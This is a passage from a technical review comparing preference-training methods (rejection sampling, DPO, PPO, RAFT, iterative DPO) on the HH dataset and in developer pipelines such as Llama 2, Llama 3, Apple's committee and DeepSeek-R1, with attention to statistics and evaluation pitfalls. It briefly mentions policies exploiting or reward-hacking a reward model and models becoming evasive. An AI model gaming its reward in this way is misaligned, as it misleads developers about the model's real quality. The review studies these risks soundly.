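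A policy's win rate depends on how ties are counted. In one of the paper's comparisons, a trained policy won 36% of the time, lost 21% and tied 43%. Its win rate is 36% of all comparisons, 57% if each tie counts as half a win, or 63% if ties are left out. All three figures are correct, so a reported win rate needs to come with the method used to count ties.

### What 100 human judgements can show

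Human judges assess the preferences that all the other measures try to predict, but they are slow and expensive. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* used 100 test queries for its human comparisons. If there are no ties and the true win rate is near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}\approx 0.098,$$

or about 10 points in either direction. A measured win rate of 58% is therefore compatible with two equally good policies.

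Ties don't solve this. Suppose human judges gave the same 36% wins, 21% losses and 43% ties. The lead is 15 points, and its margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36+0.21-0.15^2}{100}}\approx 0.145.$$

The evidence would only just favour the trained policy. With all 4,700 test queries, the margin of error would be about 2 points. If the 100 queries were split evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness, each win rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the test could detect only large differences.

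| Margin of error on a win rate near 50% | Prompts needed, without ties |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 |
| 5 points | 384 |
| 3 points | 1,067 |
| 2 points | 2,401 |

These margins cover only the choice of test prompts. Having several people judge each pair would also show how much the results vary between judges, and training each policy more than once would show how much they vary between training runs. When the methods are close, variation between runs can matter more than the choice of prompts or judges.

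### Longer answers and higher scores

People, reward models and AI judges can all rate a response as better just because it is longer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the common errors in preference data and recommends length-controlled evaluation.

A simple check for length bias is to compare win rates separately for longer and shorter responses. Suppose a new policy wins 60% of comparisons and writes the longer response in 80% of them. If it wins 65% of the time when its response is longer and 40% when it is shorter, giving both cases equal weight lowers the overall win rate to 52.5%, so most of the apparent lead is associated with length.

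Adjusting for length can overcorrect, since a longer answer sometimes contains useful information that the shorter one lacks. It is best to report the raw and adjusted results with the average length, and to do so separately for each half of the HH set, because a long answer may help on an ordinary question while a short refusal may score best on a harmful one.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness over rounds

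A harmlessness score can rise from round to round without a similar rise in helpfulness. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) observed this in *ITERALIGN*, using a method that repeatedly searches for a model's failures. In each round, the model answers red-team prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo identifies the bad answers, and GPT-4 writes principles that address those failures. The model then uses the principles to revise its answers and is fine-tuned on the revisions to produce the next model. This final step resembles rejection sampling, but it trains on corrected answers instead of the highest-scoring samples.

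Chen and colleagues tested the models on the HHH Evaluation by having them choose between two given answers. With Vicuna-7B and Anthropic's red-team prompts, harmlessness rose steadily over the rounds, while helpfulness and honesty fluctuated. They explain that most of the bad answers were harmful but already helpful and honest, so the revisions mainly corrected the harm.

The test is small, and its percentages correspond to only about 60 questions in each category.

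| Vicuna-7B | Before training | After training | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 79.3% | 93.1% | 8 of 58 |
| Helpfulness | 71.2% | 72.9% | 1 of 59 |
| Honesty | 68.9% | 72.1% | 2 of 61 |

Each question is worth 1.7 points of the helpfulness score, so changes of a few points may be noise. The rise in harmlessness is more convincing. Llama-2-7B also gained nine correct answers on harmlessness, while losing two on helpfulness, but Vicuna-13B gained only one on each. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs or test for statistical significance, and they note that Anthropic's red-team prompts resemble the test questions.

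Choosing the better of two written answers is also different from writing one, so a model could learn to recognise the harmless option and still refuse safe requests in conversation. The results are consistent with red-team training mostly improving harmlessness, but they don't measure whether the model became more evasive.

### Data and tests in 2025 and 2026

The HH set remains in use, increasingly alongside other training sets. *PLC-DPO* (2026) trains mainly on UltraFeedback and uses the original HH set as one of four other datasets to check whether its results generalise. Another of the four, HH-Golden, keeps the HH prompts but replaces the preferred responses with higher-quality ones. This addresses the weak preferred answers that Chehbouni and colleagues found, and makes the data better to imitate.

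HH-Golden is less suitable for testing reward models. If the preferred response always comes from a better source, a reward model can score well by recognising that source's style. *RLTHF* keeps the original responses and corrects their labels, but the corrected labels build one reward model's preferences into the test.

Recent experiments often test policies on general benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues used Arena-Hard and length-adjusted AlpacaEval in 2025, and Gauthier and colleagues used TruthfulQA prompts in 2026. These benchmarks can supplement the helpfulness half of the HH set, but they don't replace the harmlessness half, because none of them measures both how often a policy refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses safe ones.

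## Reward scores round by round in controlled comparisons

A fair comparison over several rounds would start two methods from the same policy, use the same prompts and training reward model for both, and score the policy from every round on one fixed test. The main experiments on the HH set either compare several methods for only one round or run several rounds of only one method.

### One round from Alpaca

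*Adversarial Preference Optimization* compares rejection sampling with two methods that also learn from losing responses. All runs started from Alpaca-7B. The policy wrote four responses to each of 66,000 prompts, a reward model trained on 20,000 human comparisons scored them, and each method updated the policy once. A test reward model trained on the full HH training set then scored each new policy's responses to 4,700 test prompts.

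| Policy after one round | Average test score | Gain over Alpaca | Rough preference over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before training | 0.922 | – | – |
| Rejection sampling | 1.204 | 0.282 | 57% |
| RRHF | 1.338 | 0.416 | 60% |
| DPO | 1.842 | 0.920 | 72% |

The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the average gain, so it only approximates a win rate. If the gains on individual prompts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected win rates would be about 54%, 56% and 64%.

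DPO gained more than three times as much as rejection sampling. RRHF, which adds a ranking term to rejection sampling's loss, gained about one and a half times as much as rejection sampling. Rejection sampling therefore achieved about two-thirds of RRHF's gain here, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' ablation, imitating the best response accounted for only about a quarter of RRHF's gain. The value of the ranking term evidently depends on the setup.

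Some of DPO's lead may be an artifact of the overlap in the two reward models' training data, which favours methods that follow the training reward closely. A larger gain may also simply reflect a larger move away from Alpaca, and the paper's KL figures don't cover every method, so they can't settle this.

Stopping after one round is also arbitrary. In Dong and colleagues' RAFT experiments, a complete run with eight samples per prompt used 31,000 to 37,000 prompts over 15 to 18 rounds, and each round after the first sampled from the updated model. A single round in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* used 66,000 prompts, all answered by the original Alpaca. RAFT thus trained on about half as many selected responses, though it made two passes over each instead of one. The table's figure for rejection sampling therefore measures its performance without fresh samples from an updated model.

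### Three rounds of rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is the only method in the paper that ran for three rounds. One series used the same reward model throughout, while the other used the adversarial reward model, updated before each round. Each round continued from the latest policy and made one pass over the selected responses.

The paper says that the gap between the two series "visibly enlarges" with more rounds. Its first version makes the same claim and lists the supporting scores from two test reward models, one trained only on the HH set and the other on HH and two other preference collections.

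| After round | HH test model: fixed, adversarial | Gap | Broader test model: fixed, adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.204, 1.251 | 0.047 | 1.546, 1.610 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 1.551, 1.586 | 0.035 | 1.896, 1.975 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 1.764, 1.807 | 0.043 | 2.106, 2.204 | 0.098 |

The gap grows on the broader test model, but on the HH test model it is slightly smaller after three rounds than after one. The growth on the broader model is 0.034 points, which could be noise. If the difference between the two policies' scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across prompts, each gap has a standard error of about 0.02, and the change between two gaps has a standard error of about 0.03. Each series also comes from a single training run, so these standard errors don't include variation between runs.

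This weakens the argument that adapting the reward model to the policy becomes more valuable with every round. The scores are consistent with a small, constant advantage.

Continuing to train the same adversarial reward model gave a less stable result. On the HH test model, the resulting policy scored 0.098 higher than the fixed-reward series after the second round but 0.140 lower after the third, when it ranked last.

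The result of one control run depends on the test model. The run used a reward model that was trained further without new pairs. Its policy scored 1.534 on the broader test model, almost the same as ordinary rejection sampling, but 0.959 on the HH model, barely above the original Alpaca. The two test models' averages differ by 0.58 for this policy and by 0.32 to 0.40 for every other. A misprint is a likely explanation. If the scores are correct, it is hard to say whether the control worked.

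With the fixed reward model, rejection sampling gained 0.28, 0.35 and 0.21 points on the HH test model in successive rounds. In the idealised best-of-4 calculation, each round gains less than the one before. The second round broke this pattern, probably because the policy had only partly learned to imitate its highest-scoring responses in the first. Continued training on similar responses could then have recovered some of the gain missed in the first round.

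The smaller gain in the third round is hard to explain because the learning rate also fell, from 0.000005 in the first round to 0.000002 in the second and 0.0000009 in the third, less than a fifth of its initial value. The smaller gain might come from the smaller training steps, less variety among the samples or errors in the reward model. Repeating the rounds with a constant learning rate would help separate these causes.

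After two rounds, rejection sampling had passed RRHF's one-round score. After three, it had reached 1.764, or 1.807 with the adversarial reward model, still below the 1.842 that DPO scored after one round. Over those three rounds, rejection sampling drew about 792,000 responses for policy training, three times as many as DPO.

The paper doesn't report multi-round runs of DPO or RRHF, so we can't conclude that rejection sampling closes the gap. A fair comparison would also give DPO two more rounds. DPO might then have pulled further ahead, or it might have started to exploit the reward model and fallen back.

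The three-round series is also limited as evidence about adversarial training, because it used only rejection sampling, the method that had benefited least in the first round. In that round, switching to the adversarial reward model raised the test score by about 0.05 with rejection sampling, 0.08 with DPO and 0.20 with RRHF.

### RAFT against PPO

Dong and colleagues compared rejection sampling with PPO on the HH set. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B policy and drew on about 82,000 prompts. A 3-billion-parameter reward model, which agreed with the human choice on 75.5% of validation pairs, provided the training reward. The same model scored responses to 4,608 test prompts, so the test rewards measure only how well each method raised the reward it was trained on.

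The experiment tracked two possible side effects, changes in perplexity and in variety. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, here about 6,000 held-out responses that human annotators had chosen. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Variety is the average share of distinct words in each 100-word stretch of the policy's own responses.

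| Policy | Reward | Perplexity | Variety | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.77 | 3.78 | 0.597 | 145 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 0.597 | 128 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 0.598 | 125 |
| RAFT, 8 samples per prompt | 2.14 | 3.92 | 0.605 | 146 |
| RAFT, 32 samples per prompt | 2.29 | 4.03 | 0.611 | 156 |

Both RAFT runs in the table used a temperature of 1.0. In the paper's main comparison, RAFT with 32 samples scores 0.22 points higher than PPO with a KL weight of 0.1. It leads the other PPO policy by 0.13 points, but RAFT with 8 samples scores slightly lower than that policy. The gap therefore depends as much on the settings as on the choice between RAFT and PPO.

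RAFT has a clearer advantage in perplexity. With 8 samples it reached almost the same reward as the second PPO policy, and its perplexity was only 0.14 above the starting policy's, compared with 0.69 for PPO. But this measure suits a method that trains by imitating text. A policy's perplexity on the annotators' chosen responses can rise because it writes badly, or because it has learned to write something different and better.

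PPO also had several disadvantages in this experiment. Dong and colleagues updated the whole model for RAFT but trained PPO with LoRA, because running all the models PPO needs at once took too much memory for full training. They tried three KL weights and two learning rates for PPO, but kept most of a software library's default settings and didn't tune how it generated responses. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to what one could do with eight A40 GPUs, but a much weaker guide to how the two algorithms would compare with equal resources. Even with LoRA, the fastest PPO configuration took 8.7 hours to level off, compared with about 7 hours for RAFT with 32 samples.

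GPT-4 and seven human judges then compared the finished policies on 100 test prompts. The table gives wins, losses and ties for RAFT with 32 samples.

| Opponent | GPT-4 | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 65, 32, 3 | 66, 14, 20 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 69, 28, 3 | 44, 32, 24 |
| RAFT, 8 samples per prompt | 48, 37, 15 | 40, 24, 36 |

The human judges clearly preferred RAFT to the first PPO policy. RAFT led the second by 12 points with a margin of error of 17, so that lead could be due to chance. GPT-4 clearly preferred RAFT to both. RAFT's responses were 22% to 25% longer than PPO's, which may explain some of the preference.

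These judgements don't match the differences in reward or perplexity well. A lead of 0.22 points predicts a win rate of 55%, but the human judges chose RAFT over the first PPO policy more than 80% of the time, excluding ties. The second PPO policy had worse perplexity than the first but did better against RAFT in the human comparison.

**The lead changed during training.** Dong and colleagues plotted reward against perplexity during each run. RAFT balanced the two better than PPO only after the reward passed about 1.85. Below that, PPO did at least as well, because the first rounds of fine-tuning changed the RAFT policy considerably. Comparing early checkpoints could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing late ones. Similarly, RAFT++ led GRPO early in training on mathematics problems and later fell behind.

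### Do extra rounds help without new human labels?

Most multi-round recipes from outside the large laboratories train one reward model on existing comparisons and use it to label new responses in every round, since paying people to do so would be too expensive. This is puzzling, because the reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than those comparisons do, so training on them directly ought to work just as well.

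Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give a detailed open recipe of this kind for Llama-3-8B. They list ten public preference datasets, about 850,000 pairs in total, as sources for the model that stands in for human annotators. The policy then goes through rounds of sampling, labelling and DPO, and the new pairs are added to the existing data. The recipe calls for two different policies to generate the responses, which lets one of them explore.

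*RLHF Workflow* bases its case for fresh samples on coverage. DPO can find the best policy from a fixed set of pairs only if the pairs cover all the responses that policy might write, as some of the same researchers had shown in an earlier theoretical paper, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Training usually moves a policy too far from its starting point for a fixed set to do this. In one of Anthropic's PPO runs, according to *RLHF Workflow*, the trained policy was on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as likely to write a given response as the starting policy. Using responses from another model creates a similar mismatch. Even between two sizes of Google's Gemma chat model, the average KL divergence on 15,000 prompts was 456 nats.

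Coverage explains why new responses would help if people labelled them. To explain why they also help when a reward model does the labelling, *RLHF Workflow* conjectures that judging responses generalises better than writing them, so a reward model might correctly rank responses that the policy hasn't yet learned to produce. As evidence, it cites a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters whose labels helped a Mistral model achieve a length-adjusted win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2. This shows that a small reward model can provide a useful signal. But the reward model had learned from a diverse set of comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether its labels helped because judging generalises better or because they carried information from more data.

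### Three rounds of iterative DPO against one offline run

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) held the data fixed at 4,700 single-turn prompts from the HH set, each with two responses. A gold reward model based on Mistral-7B relabelled the pairs and scored the finished policies on 2,500 test prompts. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses.

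Offline DPO made one pass over the relabelled pairs. Iterative DPO first trained a second Pythia-2.8B as a reward model on the same pairs. In each of three rounds, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt in a new third of the prompt set, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size.

| Policy | Wins against the starting policy | Wins against the chosen responses | Gain in gold score |
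|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 1.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | 0.16 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | 1.20 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 1.71 |

Iterative DPO was far behind offline DPO after one round, level after two and ahead after three. It started poorly partly because it had trained for fewer steps. With a batch size of 64, offline DPO took about 73 gradient steps and each iterative round took about 24, so the totals matched only after the third round. By then iterative DPO's lead was large compared with the sampling error, which is about one point on 2,500 prompts. However, Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this comparison, and the jump in the gold score between rounds 1 and 2 is hard to explain by the number of steps alone.

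The researchers repeated the experiment after randomly reversing 30% or 45% of the labels. Both methods trained on these noisy labels, but the gold reward model used to score the results was unchanged.

| Gain in gold score | No added noise | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | −1.21 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 1.20 | 0.39 | −1.51 |
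| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 1.71 | 0.82 | −1.50 |

At 30%, iterative DPO still finished ahead, but by 0.16 points instead of 0.49. At 45%, it made the policy much worse, and the final policy won only 17% of comparisons with the starting policy. Offline DPO improved the policy little with the same labels but did not make it worse. Iteration gives a reward model's errors more influence because each round uses the model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, and the next round repeats this with the updated policy.

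The noise levels are less extreme than they sound because the original labels were already uncertain. The gold reward model sampled the labels from its predicted probabilities, so about 30% favored the response with the lower gold score. Reversing another 30% of the labels leaves about 58% in agreement with the gold ranking, and reversing 45% leaves 52%. The earlier estimate for Anthropic's crowdworkers was about 75%, which is closest to the roughly 70% agreement with no added noise. Three rounds would therefore be more likely to help than to harm on real HH labels, provided the workers' mistakes are as random as the simulated ones.

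DPO's implicit reward can also rank responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that it was less accurate than a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. When they assigned labels at random, DPO on a Pythia-1.4B policy memorised them almost perfectly within three passes, while the loss of a separate reward model of the same size stayed at chance level.

They attribute the difference to the output layer. The reward model's final layer has about 2,000 parameters and gives one number per response. DPO uses the layer that predicts tokens, which has about 103 million parameters. DPO can adjust each token's probability separately, so it can more easily fit peculiarities of individual pairs. The explanation is plausible, but the rest of the network is large enough to memorise labels with either method, so the result may depend on the learning rate and the length of training.

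Their offline method, DP3O, passes the separate reward model's judgements to the policy without generating any new responses. Ordinary DPO treats the chosen response as certainly better. DP3O replaces that certainty with a target probability $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[t\log p_\theta+(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big],\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the reward model's probability that the chosen response is better, and $p_\theta$ is the probability implied by the policy's implicit rewards. At $\alpha=1$ the method is ordinary DPO. At $\alpha=0$, training on a pair with $\hat p=0.6$ widens the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards only until $p_\theta$ reaches 0.6, and narrows it if $p_\theta$ goes higher. If the reward model contradicts the label, with $\hat p=0.3$ for example, the pair trains the policy to favour the rejected response.

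The next table shows the average of each policy's win rates against the starting policy and against the chosen responses. "Hard" labels name a winner, and "soft" labels are probabilities.

| Training | Source of the labels | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Original pairs, hard | 63.3% |
| Offline DP3O | Reward model, soft | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO | Policy's implicit reward, hard | 66.8% |
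| Iterative DPO | Reward model, hard | 72.7% |
| Iterative DP3O | Reward model, soft | 74.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the separate reward model is a key factor in iterative DPO's advantage. The table partly supports this. Replacing the implicit reward with a separate model raised the iterative win rate by 5.9 points. DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO and needed only 1.55 hours of training, compared with 2.67.

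But fresh samples still matter a great deal. When both methods used soft labels from the separate reward model, the iterative version won by 6.3 points, two-thirds of the original 9.4-point gap. So calling offline DP3O comparable to iterative DPO is generous, at least on the HH set. On Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, the two performed about equally well, and DP3O took around half the time.

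The experiment doesn't include rejection sampling, so these results don't show how it compares. A useful extra run would have fine-tuned the same policy for three rounds on the best of the same eight responses, using the same reward model. The difference from iterative DPO would have measured how much the losing response contributed in each round.

### Which gaps changed

The table lists the first method's lead over the second after each round, so positive numbers favour the first method. It includes the two-round AlpacaFarm results for DPO and the CRINGE losses.

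| Comparison | Measure | Lead after each round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against rejection sampling | HH test reward model | 0.638 | Measured after one round only |
| RRHF against rejection sampling | HH test reward model | 0.134 | Measured after one round only |
| Rejection sampling with an adversarial reward model against a fixed one | HH test reward model | 0.047, 0.035, 0.043 | No clear change |
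| The same two methods | Broader test reward model | 0.064, 0.079, 0.098 | Widened slightly, possibly noise |
| The same, but continuing to train one adversarial reward model | HH test reward model | 0.047, 0.098, −0.140 | Widened, then reversed |
| RAFT with 32 samples against PPO | Training reward model | 0.13 to 0.22 for finished policies | Not reported by round |
| Iterative DPO against one offline run | Gold reward model | −1.06, −0.02, 0.49 | Reversed in favour of iteration |
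| The same, with 30% of labels reversed | Gold reward model | −0.36, −0.27, 0.16 | Reversed in favour of iteration |
| The same, with 45% of labels reversed | Gold reward model | −1.35, −1.65, −1.64 | Widened against iteration |
| Pairwise CRINGE against DPO | Win rate, in points | 1.8, 1.1 | Narrowed slightly, possibly noise |
| DPO against binary CRINGE | Win rate, in points | 4.3, 5.9 | Widened slightly, possibly noise |

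## How developers combine the methods over several rounds

A developer building a product has little reason to isolate the effect of one method. Published pipelines combine several methods and change many things between rounds, so they are good evidence of what worked at full scale but weaker evidence of why it worked.

### Llama 2: five versions in 2023

Meta began training Llama 2-Chat by fine-tuning on 27,540 written examples. It stopped collecting these examples because the model's own responses were often as good as the annotators', and it moved its annotation budget to comparisons of responses. It then trained five successive versions on preferences, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

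Annotators compared responses from two model variants and rated how strongly they preferred one. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches. To limit distribution shift, it gathered comparisons of the latest models' responses before each new version. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On Meta's own test pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 81% of the time when they rated one response significantly better, but only 55% when they rated the difference negligible.

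Until the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, drawing responses from the 70B model and scoring them with the best reward model available at the time. The smaller models trained on the 70B model's highest-scoring responses instead of their own, so their improvement combines preference training with imitation of a stronger model.

Meta estimated the potential gain from a round by comparing the highest and median rewards among $N$ samples, for $N$ up to 100. As $N$ grows, the maximum rises while the median stays the same. If scores are normally distributed, the average gap is about 1.5 standard deviations at $N=10$ and 2.5 at $N=100$. This gap is best treated as an upper limit, since RAFT achieved only a little over half of the gain available from its highest-reward samples.

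The best sampling temperature changed over the course of training. For a version of the model that had already been through RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3, well above the usual 0.7 to 1.0. This is probably because the model's outputs became less varied over repeated rounds, so a developer who kept the first round's temperature would have had less varied samples to choose from in later rounds.

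At first, Meta trained each version only on samples from the version before it. RLHF-V3, trained on RLHF-V2's samples, was better overall, but Meta noticed from reading outputs that it was worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports considerable improvement but gives no figures.

Meta describes this loss of ability as forgetting. It also mentions starting from the base model for each new version. If that applies to the whole of training, only the data carried over between rounds, so a new version could keep an ability that was rare in the latest samples only by training on older samples too.

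After the fourth version, Meta applied PPO to the rejection-sampled model before sampling again. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the response's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70B model, so a run took between 18 and 37 hours.

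Meta tracked progress by comparing each version with ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts.

| Judge | Result against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | Above 50% on both helpfulness and safety after RLHF-V3 |
| GPT-4 | Smaller lead, but above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters, about 4,000 helpfulness prompts | Final 70B model: 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

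The lead is smaller when the judge is more independent of the training. The win rate with human judges is 53%, excluding ties. The prompts also differ between the rows, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the whole difference, but Meta warns that its reward models may favour its own policy. To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored the versions with a reward model trained on varied public data. The two sets of scores had not diverged, and Meta suggests that repeated updating may have helped.

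Meta's successive versions don't isolate the effect of switching from rejection sampling to PPO, because each new version also had more comparisons, newer reward models and more prompts. Meta also changed the pool of samples along the way and chose the best of several candidate models at each iteration. PPO then started from a model that rejection sampling had already improved, so any gain includes the effect of longer training. A controlled test would take one rejection-sampled model, fix the reward model, and train one copy with PPO and another with a further round of rejection sampling, using similar amounts of compute.

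### Llama 3: the same cycle six times

A year later Meta had dropped PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Collect new human comparisons and train a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
2. Sample 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and keep the highest-scoring one.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained model on these winners together with other data.
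4. Run DPO on the most recent comparisons.

A reward model has to judge many kinds of response, and pooling every round's comparisons also worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. DPO, by contrast, trains the policy directly, so Meta gave it pairs that resembled what the current policy writes. Meta also added a likelihood term for the chosen response to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2.

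Meta preferred DPO to PPO, which it had used for Llama 2, because DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta's account gives no figures for this comparison and no scores for the individual rounds.

Meta reported that training the 405B model on its own programming answers didn't help and could make it worse, even though the 8B and 70B models improved a great deal when trained on data from a larger model. Meta then had the 405B model write solutions and tests, and revise whatever failed. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but later corrected, and training on data checked this way did help. These results suggest that much of the benefit smaller models get from selected samples comes from the stronger model that generated them. A model with no stronger teacher needs information from outside itself, such as test results.

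When Meta kept only code samples that received perfect scores from a judge model, benchmark performance fell, mainly because the filter removed the hardest prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to those prompts until they passed the filter.

### Apple's committee of models

In Llama 2 and Llama 3, each round mostly follows one line of models. Apple's 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a method that develops several lines at once. Each round starts with a "committee" of the latest models trained by fine-tuning, rejection sampling, DPO or a variant of it, and online reinforcement learning, plus the best models from earlier rounds. Annotators compare the committee's responses. Apple then retrains its reward model on the new comparisons and uses every method again to train the next set of models.

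The committee also produces training data. Each member writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the best one from the combined pool. If one model is better at maths and another at writing, picking the best response for each prompt draws on both strengths, which would not be possible if all the responses came from the better model overall.

Apple says that methods using negative examples improved reasoning skills such as maths more, while rejection sampling worked better for instruction following and writing. If this holds generally, the better method depends on the skill being trained. But Apple gives no scores to support the claim and doesn't describe an experiment that gave each method the same data and compute.

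Apple trained its small on-device model on more than a million of the committee's responses. It found that more prompts greatly helped small models, while large models depended more on careful work on data quality.

The committee's online method, MDLOO, uses the leave-one-out baseline of REINFORCE and replaces PPO's clipping with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the policy from the start of each iteration. Apple reported that MDLOO was more effective than PPO but again did not publish the comparison.

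### DeepSeek-R1: rejection sampling between two RL stages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives scores after every stage, which makes it more informative than the earlier reports. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes a long chain of thought before its answer. DeepSeek had first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and it reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. R1's four stages were meant to fix this:

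1. Fine-tuning on a small set of readable reasoning examples, many based on R1-Zero's output. This produced the checkpoint Dev1.
2. GRPO, mostly with rewards for correct answers, which produced Dev2.
3. Rejection sampling from the model at the end of stage 2. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct and readable responses, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on both to produce Dev3.
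4. More GRPO, with preference rewards added near the end, which produced R1.

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Stage 3 started again from the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, instead of continuing from Dev2. Rejection sampling therefore transferred what was learned through RL to a fresh model, as text that DeepSeek could inspect and clean first.

| Benchmark | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
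|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (precise instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev3 scores about as well as Dev2 or better on maths, which shows that the transfer worked. The other gains in stage 3 are weaker evidence for rejection sampling, because DeepSeek credits the improvements on AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot to the general and software data it added, and there is no run without that data for comparison.

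The largest gains on open-ended requests came in stage 4, with 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. Some of this may have come from training the policy to satisfy criteria much like Arena-Hard's, because DeepSeek built the helpfulness reward model from 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged using that benchmark's prompt format.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. R1 made only modest progress in software engineering, where checking each answer takes so long that it slows RL down. DeepSeek suggests rejection sampling as a remedy, since it lets a developer run the slow checks once on a large batch of samples instead of waiting for them at every RL step.

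### Open-model reports since then

Some developers tried rejection sampling and gave it up. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, found minimal gains for the compute required and noted that publicly available models struggled to pick the best response. Online DPO on maths problems didn't help either. The institute's later *Olmo 3* (2025) uses fine-tuning, preference tuning and then RL. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7B reasoning version used about 200,000 pairs for preference tuning with DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL.

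Other developers kept rejection sampling as a way to make fine-tuning data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world tasks whose training closely follows R1's. After a first RL stage, the model's correct responses are used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model, which then goes through a second RL stage. Each response must also pass another model's check of its reasoning, and the recipe favours questions on which the retained samples agree. That reduces lucky guesses, though it presumably also favours easier questions. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a looser version, in which successful responses from preliminary RL runs go back into the fine-tuning data.

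*WEFT* (2026) adapts rejection sampling to long sequences of tool use, where one failed task would normally cause the whole attempt to be rejected. WEFT has a teacher model complete the tasks in order, checks each one, and after a failure goes back only to the start of that task. If a sequence has five tasks that each succeed 80% of the time, completing it takes about 6 task attempts on average this way, compared with about 10 when every failure restarts the whole sequence. WEFT then fine-tunes a model on the finished sequences and trains it further with RL.

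**Merging specialists.** A newer technique, on-policy distillation, has taken over a job that rejection sampling did in R1 and in Apple's committee, which is combining the abilities of several models. The student writes a response, and a teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains separate specialists by fine-tuning and GRPO, then merges more than ten of them into one policy by minimising

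$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Rejection sampling gives one decision per response and trains on the text of whichever model won. Here the student gets feedback on every token of its own text, including its mistakes.

DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because estimates from single tokens are noisy. If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the true divergence is 0.51 nats, but an estimate from one sampled token is either −0.59 or 1.61.

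DeepSeek-V4 also has no conventional reward model. For tasks with no simple way to check the answer, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and RL trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust. However, a model may miss the same faults when judging as when writing, and the description of the method doesn't include a test against a separate reward model.

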